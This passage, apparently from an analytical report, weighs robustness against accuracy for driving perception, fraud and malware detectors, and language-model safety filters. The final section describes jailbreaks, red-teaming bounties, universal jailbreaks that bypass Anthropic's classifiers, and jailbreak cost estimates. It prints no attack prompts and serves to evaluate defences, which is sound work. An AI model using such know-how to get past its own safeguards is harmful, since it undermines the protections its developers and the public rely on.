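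No model matched human accuracy over the whole range, and the gap was widest for blur. The best three models beat people on pictures with very heavy random noise, where Δv was above 0.85. People did about equally well on four mathematically different kinds of noise, but at high noise levels the models did better on some kinds than others. Human results for one kind of noise can therefore be applied to the other three, but models have to be tested on each kind separately.

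Part of the gap comes from training. Shen and colleagues retrained a standard network on about 12,000 altered pictures. Its coverage of the human curve for glass blur, which looks like a view through frosted glass, rose from 57% to 77%.

Matching people, even perfectly, might be the wrong goal for a car. It makes sense to compare an eye-screening device with doctors because both do the same job, but drivers do much more than decide in a fifth of a second whether a picture contains a car. A blurred shape may be recognisable as a car without showing how far away it is or whether its brake lights are on, so the human limit can be too lax. It is also too lax where people cannot see, such as when low sun hides a pedestrian, because the model then has no requirement to meet, although the car could slow down or use radar. The limit can also be too strict, because a car with a badly blurred camera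 could stop instead of having to recognise everything a person still can.

### Operating conditions as the neighbourhood

Carmakers already have another source of limits in the operational design domain, the conditions in which they declare that an automated system may drive. These might include rain up to a certain intensity, fog down to a certain visibility, low sun and a certain amount of dirt on the lens. The neighbourhood of a road scene is then every picture the camera could take of it in those conditions. Wang and colleagues note in their survey that the draft standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 similarly defines a network's domain by "attributes of the environment".

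This neighbourhood has no single size ε, but it consists of conditions that engineers can measure on a road. A manufacturer can still make the test easier by declaring narrower conditions, just as a developer can choose a smaller ε. Unlike a smaller ε, a narrower declaration makes the product less useful, and the car must detect when conditions go beyond it.

The driving task can also supply the acceptance threshold. *Perception Characteristics Distance* (2025) proposes measuring the greatest distance at which a vision system detects objects with consistently high confidence. The accompanying dataset covers clear daylight, rainy daylight, and rainy nights with and without streetlights. A car needs to detect an obstacle before it reaches its stopping distance:

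stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

Suppose a car takes half a second to start braking, then decelerates at 7 metres per second squared on a dry road and 4 on a wet one. At 100 km/h, it needs about 69 metres to stop on the dry road and 110 on the wet one. Rain therefore increases the distance at which the car must detect an obstacle, and also makes detection harder. If the system is reliable only up to 80 metres in rain, the car can still stop in time by slowing to about 84 km/h, a limit that can be set without a human experiment.

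VIF, and therefore Δv, works for changes such as blur, noise and brightness, but not for objects that block the view. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes a road test in which a vehicle travelling at 25 mph failed to detect a stop sign partly hidden by a person, which led to an unsafe condition.

### What the driving standards require

The main standard for such failures is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It covers hazards from systems that work as built but are not good enough for the situation, such as a camera system that misses a pedestrian in the rain. It does not cover broken components or cybersecurity threats, including deliberate attacks on the model.

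*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) sets out the steps. The manufacturer identifies hazardous behaviour, including outside the declared operating conditions, and decides how much risk may remain. It then has to show that the system meets this criterion in both known and unknown scenarios, and monitor the system on the road. The standard lists several acceptable justifications for the criterion, including that the system prevents more harm than it causes or that it is at least as safe as comparable existing systems, but the manufacturer has to supply the number.

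An annex works through automatic emergency braking, where the hazard is that the car brakes for no reason and another hits it from behind. The proposed limit is that unintended braking should be no more frequent than rear-end collisions caused by human drivers:

distance between collisions = total distance driven / number of rear-end collisions

With invented figures of 600 billion kilometres and 300,000 collisions a year, the distance per collision is 2 million kilometres. The manufacturer would need about 6 million kilometres of test driving without unintended braking to support the claim at 95% confidence, by the zero-failure bound from the section on phone locks.

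Betschinske and colleagues point out that this limit is cautious because most unintended braking causes no collision, but generous because emergency braking cannot prevent every rear-end collision. The limit covers only unintended braking, so a system that never brakes would meet it. Missed obstacles therefore need a separate limit.

Turning a risk limit for the vehicle into one for its vision model is harder. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that for the higher levels of automation, ISO 21448 suggests breaking the vehicle's risk limit down into performance targets for components but "stays vague" on how. At 50 km/h and 30 pictures a second, a camera takes more than 4 billion pictures over 2 million kilometres. The permitted error rate per picture depends on how many false detections in a row make the car brake.

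ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adds guidance for AI components. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), ISO/PAS 8800 recommends deriving a model's safety requirements from sources including the definition of its input space, the safety requirements of the larger system and weaknesses found in operation. ISO's final draft has a clause on "threshold design", but manufacturers still have to work out the thresholds for their own systems. ISO has marked both documents for revision.

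### Random changes and the worst case

Rain and dirt do not search for a model's weak points, so a more natural measure for them is probabilistic robustness, the chance that the model stays right when a change δ is drawn from a stated distribution:

probabilistic robustness at x = P[ f(x + δ) = correct label ]

If one in 1,000 random changes to a picture makes the model miss a car, its probabilistic robustness for that picture is 99.9%. Its worst-case robustness is zero, because a failing change exists. Even 99.9% may be too low for driving, because at 30 pictures a second the model would make an error every 33 seconds on average. The driving system can ignore a single bad picture, but dirt on the lens may cause the same error in hundreds of pictures in a row.

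*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to train for this property. The deployer sets the share of random changes on which the model may fail, like the tolerance t in the previous section. The paper tests the method on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Right on at least 99% of random changes | Right under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
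| Ordinary | 94.4% | 79.2% | 1.3% |
| Adversarial | 84.4% | 82.3% | 47.1% |
| Probabilistic | 93.8% | 88.6% | 0.7% |

The new method loses almost no clean accuracy and does best on random changes, but gives no protection against an attacker. This is partly because, in a picture with 3,072 values, a random change typically moves the picture towards any given decision boundary by only about 1/55 of the change's total ℓ2 size (√3072 ≈ 55), while an attacker can aim the whole change at the boundary. Robey and colleagues prove that in a simple two-class task, for any fixed tolerance above zero, the accuracy lost to probabilistic robustness shrinks towards zero as the number of values grows.

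Later comparisons show the same strengths and weakness. *PRBench* (2025) compared 13 training methods and found that those aimed at random changes had better clean accuracy. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) notes that approaches like that of Robey and colleagues struggled to stay competitive under attack.

The result also depends on the distribution. Robey and colleagues changed every pixel value independently, but fog lightens whole regions of a picture together. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, address the case where nobody knows the true distribution. Their program searches a family of distributions for the one under which the model does worst. For a CIFAR-10 network and changes of up to 16/255, they report the share of initially correct pictures on which it stayed right:

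| Changes | Share still right |
|---|---|
| Independent uniform noise | 97.2% |
| Least favourable distribution found | 76.3% |
| Strongest attack | 0% |

The search that produced the 76.3% missed worse cases, as a weak attack does, so the figure is not a guaranteed minimum. When the program could adapt the distribution only to the picture's class, it found one that lowered the share to 64.9%, and the broader family behind the 76.3% should already include such distributions. The result also depends on the choice of family. If the family includes every distribution, the least favourable one always produces the worst change, and the result is the worst case again. An engineer therefore still has to decide which patterns of fog or dirt are plausible.

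Weather records that show how often each level of disturbance occurs can supply the weights. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* (McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues, 2023) averages a model's accuracy over disturbances of different sizes, but counts accuracy below a minimum usable level as zero. This suits a car that does not drive when its vision is that poor. If the car keeps driving, zero is too high a score, because a crash is worse than not making the journey.

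### What crash rates leave out

A crash rate measures the whole vehicle, including its brakes, its other sensors and the software that corrects brief errors, and it is much closer to what passengers and pedestrians care about than accuracy on blurred photographs. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles and found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026).

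But an overall rate is a poor measure of safety in a rare disturbance. Suppose that 0.5% of those miles were in fog, and that human drivers have three injury crashes per million miles in any weather. People would then have about 810 injury crashes over the whole distance, and the driverless cars about 146. If the cars were no better than people in fog, they would have about three more crashes, and the overall reduction would still round to 82%. If they were five times as dangerous as people in fog, the reduction would still be about 80%. If the company kept its cars off the road in fog, the figure would not measure their safety in fog.

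Counting foggy miles separately would help, but it would take a long time. Under the same assumptions, the cars would have to drive a million foggy miles without an injury crash to show with 95% confidence that they are no worse than people in fog. Driving that far in fog would take 200 million miles of ordinary service, during which the company would probably change the software many times. Testing the vision system in fog gives results sooner, but it can't show how many of the system's errors would end in a crash.

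Some failures do not appear in injury figures. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries.

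## Weighing attacks against everyday errors in fraud and malware detection

Unlike fog in front of a camera, people who commit payment fraud or write malicious software (malware) adapt, looking for whatever change will get past the detector. A bank or security company can often count the losses from these attacks afterwards, so it can ask how common attacks must be before protection against them justifies the extra everyday errors.

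### Neighbourhoods based on the attacker's costs

A fraud detector's input is a row of a table, with entries such as the payment amount, card type, customer's device and email domain. In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022), Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso explain why distance is a poor way to define a neighbourhood for such data. Going from $200 to $201 is a small change, but there is no natural distance between an Android phone and an iPhone. It also doesn't matter whether a change is noticeable, because a fraudster would rather get a $2,000 payment past the detector than a $201 one.

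Converting categories to numbers creates meaningless distances between them. Gerlach and colleagues, who did this with payment data, acknowledge that categories that should be equally far apart end up at different distances along a line. If four card types are numbered 1 to 4, switching from 1 to 4 counts as three times the change of switching from 1 to 2.

Kireev and colleagues measure changes in money instead. Write c(x, x′) for what it costs the attacker to turn input x into x′, g(x) for what the attacker gains if the result gets through, and τ for the smallest profit that would make the attack worthwhile. The neighbourhood is

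N(x) = { x′ : g(x) − c(x, x′) ≥ τ }

The neighbourhood of an input x contains every change that costs the attacker no more than g(x) − τ, where g(x) is what the attacker would gain, so the limit differs from one input to the next. At τ = 0, the limit equals the gain. For payments, the team assumed that using a different device costs the attacker $0.10, a different email domain $0.20 and a different type of card $20. The neighbourhood of a $15 payment then includes a new device and email domain but not a new type of card, while that of a $200 payment includes all three. The model has to be more robust where more money is at stake, which a single ε cannot express.

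The simplest defence is to hide from the model every feature an attacker could change. This makes the model immune to all the attacks considered, so any other defence has to be more accurate to be worth using. Kireev and colleagues measured how accurate models are with this defence on three public datasets, covering about 3,400 Twitter accounts (people or bots), 600,000 payments and 300,000 home loan applications.

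| Task | Accuracy with all features | Accuracy with changeable features hidden | Accuracy of guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting Twitter bots | 77.5% | 77.3% | 56.6% |
| Detecting payment fraud | 75.5% | 68.5% | 50.0% |
| Predicting loan defaults | 68.0% | 55.6% | 50.1% |

Complete protection lowers accuracy by only 0.2 points in Twitter bot detection, so the trade-off there is negligible. But loan applicants could change 28 of the 33 features, and a model without those features is barely better than guessing.

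As a compromise, the team tried adversarial training with two kinds of limit on the attacker's spending, one that was the same for every input and one that rose with the attacker's gain. On the loan data, the uniform limit did little against profit-seeking attackers and at one setting increased their profit. The gain-based limit helped against both profit-seeking attackers and those with a fixed budget. Even when it covered only attacks that would earn at least $1 million, it cut the attack success rate by 40% without affecting accuracy.

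These results depend on the estimated costs. A model trained against attackers who spend $10 gave little protection against one willing to spend $1,000. On the payment data, training with a limit of $30 reduced accuracy so much that hiding the features attackers could change was the better choice. Defenders don't need exact costs, though. If they underestimate what a change costs, the attacker can afford only some of the changes the model was trained to withstand. Defenders can also revise their estimates as prices change, whereas they can't use market prices to check whether an image perturbation limit of 8/255 is too small.

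### Malware detectors that added content cannot fool

The size of a change matters even less for malware. As Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) point out in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, nobody looks at the contents of a program file, so an attacker can change as much as he likes provided that the program still works. He can easily add harmless content, but removing the parts that do the damage would make the attack pointless.

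Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, built a detector around this difference. They described each file by features with the value 0 or 1, chosen so that attackers can easily change a 0 to a 1 but not a 1 to a 0. They then required the detector's suspicion score f to be monotonic, meaning that

if xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ for every feature i, then f(x) ≤ f(x′)

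Adding content to a file can only raise its score or leave it the same. A file that the detector flags will stay flagged however much the attacker adds, so this neighbourhood has no size limit.

Choosing the features was the hard part. The team dropped those that attackers can change in either direction, such as the network addresses a program contacts. They kept the library functions a program imports, because the program usually needs them. A trusted company's digital signature is easy to remove but hard to obtain, so they gave its absence the value 1. About half of the original 200,000 features remained.

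They tested the detector on 1.1 million programs scanned between 2011 and 2014, counting a program as malware if at least four antivirus products had flagged it. For each of five dates, they trained on 500,000 earlier scans and tested on the next 40,000. When each detector wrongly flagged about 1% of harmless files, an ordinary detector found 74.6% of the malware on average and the monotonic one found 61.9%. A fair comparison requires the same false-alarm rate because any detector can find more malware by flagging more files. They call the 12.7-point difference "the cost of security", and it varied between 8 and 20 points across the five dates.

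Most of this loss was avoidable. Incer and colleagues combined the two detectors and flagged a file if either one did, using stricter settings for each to limit total false alarms. In one test, the combination found 73% of the malware at a false-alarm rate of about 1%, compared with 74% for the ordinary detector alone. The monotonic detector caught 56% of the malware, which attackers could not hide with any of the changes considered, but they could still hide the 17% that only the ordinary detector caught.

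Microsoft uses monotonic models in a similar way. It added the first ones to the cloud service behind its Defender antivirus in late 2018, citing the work of Incer and colleagues. These models find less malware than Microsoft's ordinary models, so it runs them alongside those models instead of replacing them. Microsoft later reported that it had three in service, and that one was protecting about 200,000 devices a month from malware its other defences missed. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (Chistyakov, Lobacheva and colleagues, 2018), by a team partly from the antivirus company Kaspersky, proposed the same constraint for logs of what a program does while it runs, so that new entries can never make the program look less suspicious.

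Monotonic detectors find less malware because they cannot use evidence that a file is harmless. If they flag one app, they must also flag every app that has the same features and more. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) reduces this problem for Android apps. With the fixed list of 10,000 features that earlier detectors used, 32% of malicious apps could not be flagged without also flagging a harmless one. The new detector reads every feature, including ones that first appear after training, which lowers the figure to 3%.

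They tested their detector on 30 months of apps from a collection of 224,965. Its F1 score, which combines the share of malware found with the share of alarms that are correct, was 38.4, about a fifth lower than the 48.1 of a version without the monotonic constraint. On the same apps, the design of Incer and colleagues lost 37% compared with an ordinary detector of its kind, and monotonic versions that the team made of two other existing detectors lost 23% and 65%. No attack in the tests got past their detector, and even without attacks it scored higher than ten of the twelve existing detectors in the comparison.

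The guarantee also depends on the features. Gimenez and colleagues prove that any detector robust to a given set of changes can be rewritten as a monotonic one, if its features are processed in the right way. But when they trained a monotonic model on a standard set of features, including some whose values attackers can lower, it withstood attacks on only 73.5% of the malware tested. With 40 features chosen by hand, it withstood all of them but was poor at telling malware from harmless files. An ordinary random forest with the same 40 features distinguished them much better, and attacks defeated it on only three of 200 files. The team considers the random forest the better compromise, which is reasonable against the attacks they tried, though a stronger attack could defeat it on more files.

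*On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) offers another compromise. It treats full monotonicity as too strong and instead requires a detector to withstand additions or deletions in a limited number of a document's parts. Robustness is then again defined by a neighbourhood size, measured in document parts.

### The break-even attack rate

An ordinary model is the better choice if nobody attacks, and a robust one may be better if attacks are common. To find the rate at which the two are equally good, let ρ be the share of inputs that attackers have altered. Suppose that the robust model is less accurate by Δa on ordinary inputs and more accurate by Δr on attacked ones, and that a successful attack does as much harm as k ordinary errors. For each input, switching to the robust model adds (1 − ρ) × Δa ordinary errors on average and prevents ρ × Δr successful attacks. The switch reduces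 the total harm if

k × ρ × Δr > (1 − ρ) × Δa

or, after rearranging,

ρ > Δa / (Δa + k × Δr)

The cut-off for referring patients in eye screening came from the same reasoning, with the odds of disease where this case uses the odds of an attack.

In the image benchmarks, the best ordinary CIFAR-10 model was 99.5% accurate, and the most robust one had 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy. If the ordinary model fails under every attack, Δa is 5.9 points and Δr is 75.28 points. The break-even attack rates are

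5.9 / (5.9 + 75.28) ≈ 7.3% for k = 1

5.9 / (5.9 + 752.8) ≈ 0.8% for k = 10

At an attack rate of 7.3%, both models make about 7.7 errors per hundred inputs. *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?* (Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues, 2021) compares an older pair of models, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues and its ordinary counterpart, and puts their break-even rate at about 17% with equal costs.

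The same formula applies to the malware detectors. They raise about the same number of false alarms, so only their detection of malware matters, and ρ becomes the share of malware that attackers have disguised by adding content. If the ordinary detector misses all disguised malware and every missed file does equal harm, the monotonic detector is better when attackers disguise more than 12.7 / (12.7 + 61.9), or 17%, of malware. The combined detector loses only about one point of ordinary detection and gains 56 points on disguised malware, so its break-even rate is about 2%. This makes it much easier to justify than the monotonic detector when a security company is unsure how much malware is disguised.

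Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, use a similar calculation to argue that most companies should not build robust models. In their example, an ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, so with equal costs a robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate. This threshold favors robust models because it assumes they are as accurate under attack as on ordinary inputs. If Δr were 75 points, as in the image example, the robust model could lose only about 0.76 points of accuracy on ordinary inputs, rather than 0.95.

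They also count the cost of building the model, since robust training can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing. If the extra cost is worth D ordinary errors and the model will process n inputs, the switch pays off only if

k × ρ × Δr − (1 − ρ) × Δa > D / n

For a large bank, n may be so big that this hardly matters, but for a small company it could settle the question. Raff and colleagues accept that the answer changes if attacks are far more harmful than ordinary errors. A bank that mistakenly approves a loan to an honest applicant may get the money back, but a fraudster may already have moved it out of reach. They also argue that robust models help most where the ordinary model is least accurate. This argument is weaker, because in their own formula a company can give up more accuracy when the ordinary model is more accurate.

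### Attack rates that depend on the model

The formula uses one attack rate for both models, but attackers respond to the model they face. Suppose an attempt costs $5 and a success brings in $15. Each attempt earns $10 against the ordinary image model, which always fails under attack. Against the robust model, which fails 24.7% of the time, an attempt loses about $1.30 on average, so a rational attacker stops. If the company then sees no attacks, enters a rate of zero in the formula and goes back to the ordinary model, the attacks will resume.

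Each model should be judged at the attack rate it would attract. If attackers would supply 10% of inputs to the ordinary model and none to the robust one, the ordinary model makes about 10.5 errors per hundred inputs and the robust one 6.4. Samsinger and colleagues treat the choice between models as a game in which the defender and the attacker each pick their best response to the other. They conclude that the largest share of inputs that attackers could control may matter most in practice, and that it is easier to reason about than how often attackers will choose to attack.

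As with phone locks, repeated attempts help the attacker. Four independent attempts give a 68% chance of at least one success against the robust image model.

Defenders also adapt to attacks, which can make a robust model less valuable. Herzog and colleagues retrained their detectors every month on 400 newly labelled apps. The strongest attack succeeded against the detector without the monotonic constraint 96.5% of the time when they left the attacked apps out of retraining, but only 24.5% of the time when they included them. With those apps included, this detector scored 36.7 under attack, close to the monotonic detector's 38.4. It fell further behind, to 30.3, when the attacks were also designed to keep the altered apps from being selected for labelling. Prompt retraining can therefore replace some robustness, but only if analysts notice the attacks.

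### Unequal losses and attacks outside the neighbourhood

A single value of k hides differences between attacks. Suppose fraudsters attempt 90 payments of $20 and ten of $2,000. A model that stops only the small payments, but all of them, has a robust accuracy of 90% and prevents $1,800 of the $21,800 at risk. A model that stops only the ten large ones has a robust accuracy of 10% but prevents $20,000. For fraud, the money saved should therefore replace both k and Δr. Losses from malware also vary with the victim. If an infection does as much harm as 1,000 false alarms on a home computer and 100,000 in a hospital, one setting for all customers will suit neither group well.

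Another problem is that some attacks fall outside the neighbourhood. The monotonic detectors give no guarantee against an attacker who manages to remove the suspicious parts of a program or who tampers with the training data. If only a share s of attacks are inside the neighbourhood, and both models do equally badly on the rest, Δr shrinks to s × Δr. For the two image models, the break-even rate becomes:

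| Harm of a successful attack (k) | All attacks inside | Half inside | A tenth inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ordinary error | 7.3% | 13.6% | 43.9% |
| 10 ordinary errors | 0.8% | 1.5% | 7.3% |
| 100 ordinary errors | 0.08% | 0.16% | 0.8% |

An attacker whose method is blocked has a reason to look for another, so s may fall once the robust model is in use. Past attacks don't reliably predict how far it will fall.

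### Expected cost, minimum requirements and the worst case

Minimising the expected cost, as the break-even formula does, is defensible when the deployer can estimate the attack rate, bears the losses itself and can change the model if circumstances change. Card fraud comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, at least where the bank reimburses its customers. Bunzel likens the loss of accuracy to an insurance premium, and suggests that a company might accept a loss of two points but find a model unusable after a loss of ten. Both judgements need an attack rate to justify them. If Δr is 75 points and k is 10, even a ten-point loss lowers the expected cost once attacks exceed 1.3% of inputs.

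Expected cost doesn't account for the way a large loss can hurt out of proportion to its size, which is why people pay more for insurance than they expect to lose. For the same reason, a small firm that one fraud could bankrupt may sensibly choose the robust model even when attacks are rarer than the break-even rate.

Under a minimum robustness requirement, the deployer instead picks the most accurate model among those whose robust accuracy in a stated neighbourhood reaches a set level. This approach is easier to defend when nobody knows the attack rate, or when the losses fall on people who had no say in the decision. A bank that leaves fraud losses with its customers could minimise its own costs with a fragile model, so a regulator has good reason to set a minimum instead of relying on the bank's estimate of k.

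Every minimum for robust accuracy still implies a judgement about attack rates. In the image experiments with the TRADES training method, one change of setting raised robust accuracy by 2.0 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.1 points. A minimum that forces this change reduces total harm only if attacks exceed 35% of inputs when an error on an attack is as harmful as an everyday error (k = 1), or 5% when it is ten times as harmful (k = 10). A regulator can do this calculation before setting the minimum and consider whether attacks are likely to be that common or that harmful.

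A worst-case rule picks the model that does the least harm at the most damaging attack rate. If a successful attack is at least as bad as an ordinary error, the harm from either model rises with the attack rate, so the worst case is the highest rate attackers could reach. Applying the rule then means using the break-even formula with that maximum in place of ρ. If attackers can control at most 5% of inputs, the rule picks the ordinary image model for k = 1 and the robust one for k = 10.

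If attackers might control every input, accuracy on ordinary inputs no longer counts. For the home loans, a lender following this rule could end up hiding 28 of the 33 features and using a model that is right 55.6% of the time. Such a strict rule makes sense only if a single successful attack would be intolerable or an attacker could repeat it on every input. Even then, there must be some other way to handle the ordinary cases that the model gets wrong, such as human review.

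## Attacks stopped and harmless requests refused by language-model safeguards

A bank can add up its losses from fraud, but the companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trying to prevent harms that have rarely or never happened, such as an amateur making a chemical weapon with a model's help. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and they add filters, which are classifiers that read the conversation and stop it if it looks dangerous. A filter strict enough to stop most attackers will also block some harmless requests from chemistry students and nurses. It also uses computation, and it slows the service if users have to wait while it checks an answer.

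A jailbreak is a way of presenting requests to a model that gets past these safeguards. Testers define the range of jailbreaks a model should withstand by the attackers' time, skill, money and access to the system, much as testers of phone fingerprint sensors grade fake fingers. They can't define it by the distance between requests, because two requests with hardly a word in common can ask for the same thing, and changing one word can make a harmless request dangerous. Testers pay people to attack the model, which is called red teaming. A result such as "no bypass in 1,000 hours" applies to those people, given what they were paid and what they were told about the safeguards.

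### Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that the AI company Anthropic built to stop universal jailbreaks, meaning attacks that work on the vast majority of dangerous questions in a field. The researchers chose this target because an amateur weapon-maker would need many detailed, correct answers and could not tell when one was wrong, so an occasional lucky answer would be of little use.

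The filters start from a "constitution", a written list of what the model may and may not discuss. For example, the model may explain the properties of household chemicals but not how to purify restricted ones. A language model writes many examples of allowed and forbidden content, and programs translate, reword and disguise them. Two classifiers are trained on the results. One checks the user's request, and the other scores the answer as the model writes it. This lets the second classifier stop a dangerous answer partway through, without making users wait for a check of the whole text.

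Sharma and colleagues had people attack a prototype safeguard and tested a later version against machine-generated attacks. In the prototype test, 183 active participants, each offered up to $15,000, spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. None of their 113 reports answered all ten with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which was too much for a commercial product.

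The later version had much smaller drawbacks. It cut the success rate of the machine-generated attacks from 86% to 4.4%, and raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of computation by 23.7%. The traffic sample was 5,000 conversations, so the increase was about 19 refusals. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary of the work, notes that this increase was not statistically significant.

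The thousands of hours and the 0.38 points come from different systems, the first set more strictly than the second, so they do not describe one product. A fairer test of a usable system came in February 2025, when Anthropic put filters against chemical-weapons questions online for a week and 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get past them. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but then four people did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Participants had two advantages over real attackers, since an automatic grader told them when an answer was good enough and Anthropic repaired nothing during the week.

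The 86% also depends heavily on the choice of attacks. On a sample of prompts people wrote for the prototype test, only about 14% of attacks succeeded against a model with safety training and no filters. Sharma and colleagues think the rate was this low because participants had often changed the meaning of the questions to get past the filters, which made the answers less harmful.

The classifiers' cut-offs were chosen to catch the most jailbreaks while adding at most 0.5 percentage points to the refusal rate on one collection of real conversations, with looser limits on two other tests. These limits keep the product usable but don't guarantee any particular level of robustness.

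### The successor system

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, rebuilt the filters after finding new weaknesses. The old output filter checked only the answer, so they replaced the separate input and output filters with an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the request. This worked better but used 50% more compute. They then added a low-compute first filter that checks all traffic and passes on only suspicious exchanges. In the final version, this filter is a simple formula applied to the main model's internal activity, which adds almost no compute because the model has already produced that activity. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the system combines the two scores to make the final decision.

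Red teamers tried to get each version to answer eight forbidden questions. The table counts "high-risk" bypasses, which drew answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's on more than five of the questions.

| System | Computation, relative to the last generation | High-risk bypasses found | Bypasses per 1,000 attempts | Refused on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
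| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is the saving in computation. The previous generation added about 24% to the compute needed to run the model, while the final version adds less than 1%.

Cunningham and colleagues report a refusal rate of 0.05% for their final system, about a third lower than the 0.073% they report for a last-generation system on the same measure. They also compare the 0.05% with the earlier paper's 0.38%, which makes the improvement look more than sevenfold. Their two intermediate versions refused less than the final one.

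The evidence for greater robustness is also weak because it rests on one bypass. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 bypasses on average, but would produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The questions and the payments also changed between the second and third versions. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final version in an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks. Nobody in the bounty program found one for the two-stage system either, but experts outside the program did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

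### Which published results are comparable

Most developers' figures can be compared only with other figures from the same test. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence that the model itself has become better at refusing such requests. However, the 8.5% that Astra did not refuse cannot be compared directly with the 4.4% for the 2025 classifiers, because the attacks, the subject and the definition of success all differ, and OpenAI runs further filters around the model.

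Hours without a universal jailbreak are also hard to compare. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, June 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 withstood more than 1,000 hours of testing in an outside bounty program without a universal jailbreak, fewer than the 1,736 hours for the system above. But those testers sought help with cyberattacks rather than answers about weapons. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, also made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in a brief first attempt.

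The Institute's results are more comparable over time because it tests many companies' models. Every system it had tested by December 2025 could be bypassed in some way, but the time needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen about 40-fold, from minutes to several hours (UKTN, 2025). Davies, who works at the Institute, gives a range from ten minutes to seven hours in *State of Jailbreaks*, and found that the subject of the request matters as much as the model. In one comparison, finding a jailbreak took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Institute needed six hours to find a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request it tried, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the Institute could not verify the final version.

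The best comparison between companies is *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI. FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four developers' models and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field.

| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
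|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all fields tested, $24 for cyberattacks alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably above $14,000 |

These costs are for an attacker with little skill who uses FAR.AI's tools, and an expert might spend much less. Attackers can also choose which model to break. As long as one capable model costs $58 to break, making a second model twice as hard to break protects the public only from misuse of capabilities that the first one lacks.

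FAR.AI also published a minimum standard, which lists attacks that every leading model should withstand. The standard is based on defences that some developers already use, just as Google's 7% limit for fake fingerprints is based on current practice.

### One bypass that works on everything

An average success rate doesn't show whether a filter fails occasionally on any attempt or every time against a few jailbreaks. Two filters might each let through 1% of attempts. With the first, every attempt has its own 1% chance of success. With the second, 1% of jailbreaks work, but those work on every question. An attacker who needs 100 answers has to make about 10,000 attempts against the first filter but only about 200 against the second, 100 to find a working jailbreak and 100 to use it. The attacker can then share the jailbreak with people who have no skill.

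As with phone locks, the success rate per attempt is a poor measure of security when the number of attempts is unlimited. At the 4.4% success rate of the 2025 classifiers, 50 independent attempts would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. The time and effort each attempt takes protect the system. If a person needs five minutes per attempt, the 10,000 attempts against the first filter take 104 eight-hour days. If a program makes one every five seconds, they take 14 hours. Suspending accounts that repeatedly trigger the filter, and making new accounts hard to open, can therefore add more protection than halving the success rate.

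Partial successes help an attacker less than they appear to. The best participant in the 2025 prototype test got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an amateur needed such an answer at each of ten steps, and had an independent 60% chance of getting each one, they would get all ten only 0.6% of the time. Sharma and colleagues use a model of this kind and stress that it is only an illustration. Its main assumption, that the steps are independent, fails for a universal jailbreak, because the steps then succeed or fail together.

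Jailbreaks that get past the filter can also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues applied two kinds of jailbreak to hard but harmless science questions, and the model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. A test should therefore measure what the attacker learns as well as whether the filter detects the attack.

### From the harm to a required level

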